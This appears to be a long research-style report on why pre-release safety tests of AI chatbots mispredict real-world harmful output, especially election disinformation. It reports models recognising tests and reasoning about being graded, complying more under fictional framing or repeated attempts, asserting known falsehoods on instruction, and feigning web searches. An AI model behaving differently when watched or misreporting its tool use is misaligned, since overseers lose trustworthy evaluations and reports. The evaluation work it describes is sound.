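A fictional framing can make the model more likely to write harmful text and the filter more likely to miss it, because the filter is usually a trained model too and a story may mislead it in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model supplies harmful text for 5% of plain requests and 20% of fictional ones, and that the filter misses 10% of the harmful text written in answer to plain requests but 60% of the harmful text inside stories. Then 12% of fictional requests succeed, whereas a developer who assumed the filter worked equally well on fiction would expect 2%. Developers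 therefore need to test both the model and the filter under each framing.

Standing instructions can also make a model less safe, because many customers build products with instructions they write themselves. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert claims it knew were false, when it judged the claims to be low-harm. Tests with no instructions or with the claude.ai instructions would not reveal this. The health chatbots whose builders told them to give false answers are a more serious version of the same problem.

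The product may refuse an innocent question about computer security that the model itself would probably have answered. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused legitimate requests on sensitive subjects in Anthropic's tests, but the company set Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless requests as a precaution. These classifiers block harmless requests less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

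Even small technical differences between the test setup and the live product can matter. When Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on real conversations, such differences caused most of their largest forecasting errors. They suspect the main cause was a separate pipeline for generating the answers, which they have since replaced.

### A disputed test of election answers

Outside testers face the same choice of interface, usually with less control over the safeguards. *AI doesn't have all the answers* (Los Angeles Times, 2024), an opinion article by the organizers of an early election test, describes how about 50 experts judged five models' answers to common voter questions. The test used developer interfaces, and the organizers acknowledged that these don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. They justified this choice by arguing that the chatbots and other services depend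 on the same underlying systems.

The choice was disputed before the US midterms of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI products that researchers ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. They took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions so that the wording would resemble what voters ask. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions contained outdated or inaccurate information, compared with a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

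In November 2026, NPR reported Anthropic's objection to the test in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test had used the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is plausible, since the claude.ai instructions greatly improved how the model handled harmful single prompts, but they wouldn't necessarily correct a wrong registration deadline. The nonprofit's reply is more relevant evidence, though its strength depends on how many questions the nonprofit repeated. With 100 questions on each interface and an error rate near one in three, the difference between the two rates would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the results could easily look comparable even if the website were moderately more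 accurate.

The researchers could settle this by putting the same questions to both interfaces on the same day and having graders mark the answers without knowing which interface produced them. The timing matters because products change during an election. OpenAI announced on October 20, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), that official information on registration, deadlines and polling places was now available in ChatGPT. An answer from early October might therefore differ from what a voter would have seen in the last week of the month. A test through OpenAI's developer interface could miss the addition.

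If Claude's errors were due to the developer interface, people who use claude.ai could worry less about the one-in-three figure. It would still concern anyone using a voter guide that a newspaper or campaign had built on Claude without adding its own safeguards.

Another of Gardner's figures shows how an interface problem could look like a refusal. In Spanish, 32% of the voting answers were "a refusal, an error or no answer", compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A failed connection would raise this number just as a refusal to discuss elections would, so the 32% is not a refusal rate. The gap is a problem for Spanish-speaking voters either way.

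### Can a model tell a test from real use?

A tester could reproduce every safeguard and still get misleading results if the model recognizes the test. In July 2026, Williams and colleagues published three measures of this evaluation awareness for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They collected trajectories (full records of a conversation or task) from real ChatGPT use and from six groups of conventional tests.

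For the first measure, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each trajectory and classified it as real use or a test. For the other two, monitoring models read the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while it worked. One searched for explicit statements that the task was an evaluation of GPT-5.2's alignment. The other searched for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading the work.

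| Measure | Tests of scheming and reward hacking | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classified the trajectory as a test | At least 98.9% | 5.38% |
| Model wrote that it was in an alignment evaluation | 1.20% to 26.80% | 0.018% |
| Model reasoned about oversight or grading | 61.87% to 76.03% | 0.12% |

The detector recognized between 98.9% and 100% of trajectories as tests in all six groups of tests. Its reasoning suggested it relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file with a typical name for a test solution. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

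This is strong evidence that GPT-5.2 can identify such tests when asked, but weaker evidence that the model had identified them while doing the task, because the detector was asked directly and could examine the finished trajectory. In the alignment tests, the detector recognized a test far more often than the model wrote that it was being evaluated. The model may not have noticed, or it may have noticed without writing it down. Written reasoning could become a less reliable guide to what a model has noticed, since Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling what its reasoning contains.

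The six groups covered scheming, reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating on a task), two sets of coding tasks and two sets of questions with definite answers. None tested whether a model refuses misuse requests. A typical refusal prompt, such as one from Anthropic's election test, has no solution file and may look like an ordinary message, so the detection rate for such prompts could be much lower than 98.9%.

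It could also be high because a harmful request may itself suggest a test. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 10,000 is a test and that half of those tests contain a harmful election request. A million conversations would then include 50 harmful requests from testers and, at Anthropic's rate of 0.002%, about 20 from real users. A model that classified every harmful election request as a test would be right about 71% of the time without detecting anything artificial in the wording.

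For refusal tests, harmful test prompts should be compared with real harmful requests on the same subjects, not with average traffic. A detector could separate test prompts from average traffic perfectly just by spotting harm. If it could also separate them from real harmful requests, testers would know that something other than the harm distinguished their prompts.

The 5.38% figure is also limited because Williams and colleagues included only ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts and the developer interface. Automated requests with fixed formats and exact character limits, like those of the French news network, might resemble a test much more than a typical chat does. If so, a model's behavior in tests could match its behavior in some influence operations more closely than its behavior with ordinary users.

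Testers can remove many of the signs of a test by starting from real conversations. Williams and colleagues cut ChatGPT conversations off after one of the user's messages and had the model write the next answer. On all three measures, the rate of evaluation awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

### Does recognizing a test change refusal?

A model that detects it is being tested could refuse more or less often than it would in ordinary use. Safety training may reward refusing prompts that look like tests, so the model may refuse more of them, and its score would then overstate its safety. The model may also comply more readily because it infers that nobody will use the answer, in which case the score would understate its safety.

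In their 2025 paper *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem identified a pattern in the internal states of open-weight reasoning models that tracked awareness of being tested. They strengthened or weakened this pattern and measured, among other things, how readily the models complied with harmful requests. The size and direction of the effect varied between models, so a developer can't know whether to raise or lower a model's refusal score to account for test awareness, or by how much, without testing that model.

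Williams and colleagues also found signs that awareness affects behavior. Their monitoring models flagged awareness as influencing GPT-5.2's decisions more often in alignment tests than in the simulated conversations. These classifications rely on GPT-5.2's written reasoning and concern alignment tests, so they don't show whether awareness would make the model refuse more or fewer harmful requests.

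A model's refusal rate can differ between answers that mention a test and answers that don't, even when mentioning a test has no bearing on refusal. Suppose a model receives 100 blatant requests and 100 subtle ones. It refuses 95% of the blatant requests and mentions a test in 40 of them, while it refuses half of the subtle ones and mentions a test in five. If mentioning a test makes no difference to refusal within either group, the model will still have refused 90% of the requests where it mentioned a test and only 67% of the others, because blatant requests make it more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse.

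A tester could avoid this problem with matched prompts, sending each harmful request once as an ordinary message and once with signs of a test, such as a numbered heading or an answer format. Doing the same with harmless requests would check whether the model is just reacting to the odd format. Abdelnabi and Salem instead changed the model's internal state, which keeps the wording the same but may disturb other things the model has encoded. Agreement between the two methods would be more convincing than either result alone.

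### Could a story and a test look unreal in the same way?

Fictional framing might change refusals partly for the same reason that evaluation awareness does. A story about an invented election has no real voters, and neither does an artificial test, so a model that complies when a request appears to have no real consequences might comply in both cases.

If the argument is right that a sense of unreality lowers refusal in fiction, then recognizing a test should lower refusal too. A model that refuses less in stories but more in tests it recognizes would be evidence against the argument, unless training to pass tests had outweighed the effect of unreality. Test awareness raises refusal in some models and lowers it in others, so the argument can at best apply to some of them.

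Existing results on framing only loosely support the idea that real consequences increase refusal. Claude and GPT-5.5 refused Kanke's requests for misleading arguments much more often when the user mentioned running a political campaign. But mentioning a campaign also makes the request more political, which could by itself explain the increase. VirtualCrime doesn't test the idea, because Tang and colleagues always told the models in the planning tasks that they were in a simulation.

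A framing can work without making the situation seem imaginary. The professional wrappers in the relay study removed most refusals even though they presented the work as serious analysis. A framing can also work by making a request look permitted. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does, and such claims give the model no reason to think the situation is imaginary.

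A fair test would present each harmful request both plainly and inside a simple story, and would run each version with and without signs of a test. The invented compliance rates below show what a tester might find in a model that complies more when it detects a test.

| Request | No signs of a test | Signs of a test, separate causes | Signs of a test, shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5% | 15% | 15% |
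| Fictional | 25% | 35% | 25% |

If fiction and test signs work separately, the signs add ten points in both rows. If both work by making the request seem unreal, the signs add little to a story that already does so. To tell which is true, the tester would need requests with room for compliance to rise, because a story that already succeeded 98% of the time could gain at most two points.

If fictional framing and recognizing a test both raise compliance by making requests seem less real, ordinary refusal tests would also underestimate the effect of fiction. In the example, fiction raises compliance by 20 points in real use but by only 10 in a test the model recognizes, because the plain requests in that test already seem less real.

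Evidence from inside the model would be stronger. Researchers could use ordinary requests without fiction to find how the model's internal state differs between tests and real use, then check whether adding a story shifts that state in the same direction as a test does. They would then need to undo only that shift. If the model then refused harmful requests inside stories but still helped novelists with harmless ones, a good explanation would be that it represents both stories and tests as unreal. If it refused everything, or nothing changed, the similarity between stories and tests would probably be superficial.

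## Can the rate of harmful output be forecast before release?

OpenAI can forecast some kinds of harmful output in ChatGPT fairly well. It has an unreleased model reply to real conversations, measures how often the replies are harmful, and compares that rate with the rate in real use after release. Half of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate it later measured. But none of them covers disinformation or fake campaign material, and an average rate is a poor predictor of what one persistent user can get the model to produce.

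### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced the method in June, and Williams and colleagues give the details. It has five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and deletes the rest.
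2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. A grading model labels each reply using fixed instructions for each category. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on the new model's real replies and compares the rates.

A user might spend four messages building a story about a corrupt mayor and then ask the model to write the mayor's leaflet. The simulation keeps those messages, the older model's answers and the final request, so the new model gets the framing exactly as the user wrote it. A random sample of conversations also shows roughly how often users choose each framing, which tests with invented prompts can't measure.

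However, the simulation replaces only one reply, so it omits any rephrased request the user would have sent after the new model refused. Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, but most of their conversations presumably came from people who weren't trying to get around a refusal.

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. The graders tracked 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and help with violent crime, and nine kinds of misbehavior by the model, such as lying about its tools.

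### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's challenging prompts, which come from real conversations in which earlier models gave bad answers. The other assumes each rate will be the same as the previous model's.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%), about as often as chance. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the simulation was right in all five cases where only one method was.

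Nobody could have picked out these 13 cases before release, either, because they depend on how much the rates changed afterward. Across all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times. This smaller advantage is closer to what a developer faces when deciding whether to believe a forecast.

Exact rates were harder to predict. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

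| Category | Observed | Simulation | Challenging prompts | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | not covered | 11.0 |

The simulation was almost exactly right about both kinds of wrongdoing, but its forecasts were too low in eight of the 11 categories of disallowed content. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make a model look ready for release when it isn't.

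Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and OpenAI observed 35.2, so the forecast was off by a factor of 21. Assuming no change in the rate would have been off by a factor of only about three. Calculator hacking is unrelated to misuse, but the error shows how far off a single forecast can be.

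Before looking at the results, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the simulation would forecast better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but the test did not support it. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score, which measures how improbable a forecast made the observed count, was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Assuming no change was often a good guess because the two models had about the same rate of misbehavior in many categories. The simulation did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less.

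The average result against the challenging prompts was better but barely significant (p = 0.047), and the history of the forecasts weakens it. The team froze its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved its method and froze new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, it corrected two errors in the baselines that had favored the simulation. The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, did not significantly beat either simple method.

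Without the technical differences between the simulation and the live product, the largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could make the forecasts much more accurate.

Engineering can't remove the uncertainty about what people will ask. In a typical category, the rate of misbehavior varied more over the weeks one model was in use than between successive models. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this variation. But requests about politics probably change more than most as a vote approaches, so conversations from March may be a poor basis for forecasting the rate of misbehavior in the last week of October.

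### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now publishes some forecasts when it releases a model. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, called the method experimental and warned of significant biases. It estimated that 56 per 100,000 of GPT-5.5's answers might violate the harassment policy before other safeguards intervened. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

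According to the July card, OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it simulated both models with the same updated method. Most of the large apparent drop must therefore come from the way OpenAI measured harassment. The company acknowledges that its changes made it infeasible to check the April forecasts fairly against real use. This undermines one of the method's main attractions, that outsiders can hold a developer to a published number.

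The updated simulation seems more accurate. When OpenAI used it to reproduce GPT-5.5's behavior on GPT-5.5's own conversations, its estimates were off by a median factor of 1.2. That test doesn't include errors from changes in what people ask, so the forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol may be further off.

OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. The two statistically significant changes were a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in disallowed mental health responses. OpenAI used a threshold that would flag about one unchanged category in ten by chance, and it didn't correct for testing several categories, so either change could be a false alarm.

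In September, OpenAI applied the simulation to more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra. The simulation predicted about 53% fewer cases of more serious misbehavior for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. In most of these cases the model overstepped its instructions, so they provide little evidence about users who want harmful text.

### Why challenging prompts are poor predictors

Scores on challenging prompts sometimes moved in the opposite direction from real behavior, so they would have given developers the wrong forecast. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 answers.

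One cause is that the prompts come from conversations that earlier models handled badly. A new model may improve on those prompts while getting worse on others, or the reverse, as apparently happened with GPT-5.1.

A test can also be too easy to register a change. All the models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt about extremism, while the real rate rose eighteenfold, fell by more than half and then rose almost sixfold. Williams and colleagues counted these three ties as wrong predictions, which is reasonable because the test did not detect the changes. Without the ties, the challenging prompts would have predicted correctly in 7 of 10 cases instead of 7 of 13.

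Grading errors can have the same effect. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on hateful content, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and found that the score was low because the test had counted translations of hateful text as failures, even though OpenAI's policies allow such translations.

Challenging prompts are still useful for finding weaknesses, especially when a harm is too rare or too serious to wait for in real conversations. But a rising score on these prompts is not evidence that users will receive less harmful text.

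In *GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the shift from difficult prompts to real traffic. He doesn't much mind if someone can jailbreak a model into making hateful statements, as long as such statements are rare in practice. This makes sense for insults that only the requester will read, but it is less convincing for propaganda, because one operator can publish the results of a few successful requests to thousands of people.

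### No forecast for disinformation

None of the 20 categories in Williams and colleagues' appendix is disinformation, election interference or political manipulation. The best evidence that developers can forecast harmful output therefore does not cover the kinds of misuse that matter here.

Some categories overlap with deceptive campaign content. Extremism includes propaganda for extremist causes, and non-violent wrongdoing covers help with illegal acts, which could include some election offenses. "Fabricated facts" applies when a model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise, so it doesn't cover a false story about a candidate that a user requested. A model could write thousands of legal but deceptive campaign posts without affecting any of the 20 rates much.

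The choice of conversations would be a problem even with a suitable category. Williams and colleagues left out the developer interface, which suits automated operations like the one in Bangladesh. They also left out users who don't share their data and Temporary Chats, a mode for conversations users don't want kept in their history. Someone planning a deceptive campaign has an obvious reason to choose the more private settings, so the real rate of such requests could be higher than the rate in the sample, though nobody can tell from the sample by how much.

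Conversations with file attachments are also missing, for technical reasons. This probably excludes many ordinary editing tasks, such as shortening an uploaded article or making it more slanted. Most people who ask for this are honest, but influence operators also rely heavily on rewriting.

Political misuse may also be too rare for the simulation to measure. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to work for behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If 0.002% of ChatGPT conversations included requests for election misuse, the rate that Anthropic found, and ChatGPT complied with one in ten, harmful election content would appear in one conversation in 500,000.

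OpenAI could avoid this problem by searching a much larger pool of conversations for election requests, replaying only those, and then adjusting for how rare they are. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures in general, with developers oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. The search would have to find editorial requests whose purpose is hard to see, or it would miss the same cases as a test of plain requests.

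### What outsiders can learn from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use a public collection. *WildChat* (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their conversations anonymously, and gathered about a million between April 2023 and May 2024.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these WildChat conversations with three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. They also correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but an outsider using them to compare two models would still be wrong in more than a third of cases.

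The collection works less well for newer uses of AI. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times as large for six categories involving tools and longer tasks as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Few would probably resemble a long session in which an operator builds a network of fake accounts.

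WildChat lets outsiders compare companies' models on the same requests. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag misaligned behavior. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll warn that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may favor other OpenAI models. The close agreement may also mean that both methods mostly measure general quality, such as avoiding invented facts, in which case the ranking would be a poor guide to disinformation.

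Researchers could replay the same conversations with a rubric for political deception. A false campaign leaflet is visible in the answer, so they wouldn't need the model's private reasoning, which helps mainly with judging whether a model meant to mislead. Finding enough relevant requests would be difficult. At Anthropic's rate of 0.002%, the full million conversations would contain about 20 that broke election rules. If a model complied with four of them, the margin of error on its 20% compliance rate would be nearly 20 percentage points either way.

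The true number could be higher, since the collection dates from a different period, or lower, since its users had agreed to publication. A researcher would have to count to find out. Twenty real requests would still show how people worded them and which framings they used.

### What happens when a user tries ten times?

If a user makes n independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success, the formula for at least one success simplifies to

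1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 failed about 6% of Anthropic's simulated influence-operation conversations, for a score of about 94%. If each attempt independently had a 6% chance of failure, a user who tried ten times would have about a 46% chance (1 − 0.94¹⁰) of getting something harmful at least once.

A 6% failure rate is an average, so the chance that a particular harmful request succeeds may be higher or lower. The failures may cluster in a few scenarios that the model handles badly.

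| Where the failures occur (invented figures) | Success on one attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 scenarios fail 6% of the time | 6% | 46% |
| 12 scenarios fail half the time, the rest never | 6% | 12% |
| Six scenarios always fail, the rest never | 6% | 6% |

*Averages over users who each have one of the 100 scenarios.*

All three models would get the same test score. In the last row, trying again doesn't help, because a user succeeds either on the first try or never. The formula then overstates the average user's chances by a factor of nearly eight, but understates them by half for users with one of the six weak scenarios.

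Clustering offers less protection against people who can change their approach. If six of the 100 scenarios always fail, a user who tries ten different ones has about a 48% chance of finding at least one of the six. The user can then repeat the successful request at will. An influence operator can divide up a campaign in many ways, so this may be the more realistic case.

Developers could help by publishing the number of failures for each scenario. In Anthropic's September set, each of the 16 influence-operation scenarios has ten conversations. A score of 90% would mean 16 failures, which could be one in every scenario or ten in one and six in another. The first pattern would suggest that persistence works in almost any scenario, while from the second Anthropic would know which two scenarios to fix.

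Testers can also directly measure how often repeated attempts succeed. In prompt-injection tests that OpenAI ran with Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This method doesn't assume that attempts are independent, but the result still depends on which attacks are used. A similar estimate for disinformation, broken down by framing, would be more useful than a refusal rate for single prompts.

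### Forecasting the worst request from a small sample

The request most likely to produce harmful output after a model's release may not be in the test. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast that request's probability of success from the probabilities for the tested requests. Even requests that fail in the test have some small probability of success, and these small probabilities can help predict the larger ones of untested requests.

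Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that the largest probabilities often follow a regular pattern,

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten most dangerous requests in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods, gives reasons to expect this pattern under fairly general conditions.

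Suppose that one request in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of success, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. The value of −ln Q then falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests, one request in 10,000 has at least about a 0.56% chance of success, and one in 100,000 has at least about a 2.1% chance. A developer can use this method to estimate a danger that hasn't appeared in the test.

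Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, but it is much better than concluding from 900 failed requests that the danger is zero. Across all their settings, their method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

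Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because calculating that takes little compute. A model can express the same instructions in many ways, so the probability of any harmful answer is higher. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

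The forecasts also assume that requests after release come from the same source as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not test users who adapt to refusals. If the test uses plain requests and users switch to fictional ones, the test results may be no guide to how often the fictional requests produce harmful output.

### Ordinary rewording can matter as much as a framing

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied whole answers on a larger scale. They sent 313 plain harmful requests to five open-weight models, once with the model set to give its most likely answer and then 10,000 times with the usual random variation. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

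| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The middle three models look almost equally safe after one answer, but not after 10,000. Some of the increase may come from grading errors. If a grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to produce harm after 10,000 answers each, even from a model that never produced any. The same grader flagged far fewer requests for Olmo, so grading errors probably don't explain the whole increase. But some models' safe answers may be easier to misjudge than others'.

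Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute. To get by with fewer, Angell and colleagues changed the model's internal state to make it refuse less, using the refusal direction identified in earlier research. They sampled harmful answers from this altered model and corrected for how much less likely the original model was to write them. For example, if the altered model gives harmful answers half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely from the original, the original's rate is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01%. They could estimate rates that low from 500 answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

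Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to disguise them. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million with the original wording to 28% with the most successful rewording. For Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. These are the highest of 25 results, so a typical rewording would have a smaller effect.

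If a tester compares one plain request with one fictional version and finds a 20-point difference, the fictional framing may have caused it, or the tester may have happened to choose an unusually safe wording for the plain request. Testing several wordings of each version would show whether the framing matters more than ordinary rewording.

Angell and colleagues also used the rewordings to test forecasts. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to a test set and used it to predict the highest risk in the remaining 70%. The prediction was close, but because the 25 versions of each request were divided at random, almost every original request would have had versions in both sets. The result shows that forecasts can extend to new wordings of familiar requests. To show that they extend to new kinds of misuse, a researcher would have to keep whole subjects or framings out of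 the test set.

Developers also want to see what rare failures look like so they can fix them. *PosteriorBench* (November 2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of a chosen rare behavior. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples the original model until it produces real examples and then trains a copy on them. The baseline works only if the behavior is common enough to appear in those samples. The benchmark also includes behaviors that a search for text patterns can detect, such as profanity or switching languages, but such a search can't detect a false claim in a fluent news article.

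### The "evaluation gap"

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, February 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in real use. It also says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes the gap harder to close.

OpenAI's simulation, which appeared four months later, narrows the gap for common failures in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but the gap for disinformation remains as wide as the report describes. OpenAI could start to close it by adding political deception to its categories, analyzing traffic from the developer interface as well, and publishing a forecast that it later checks using the same way of measuring the rate.
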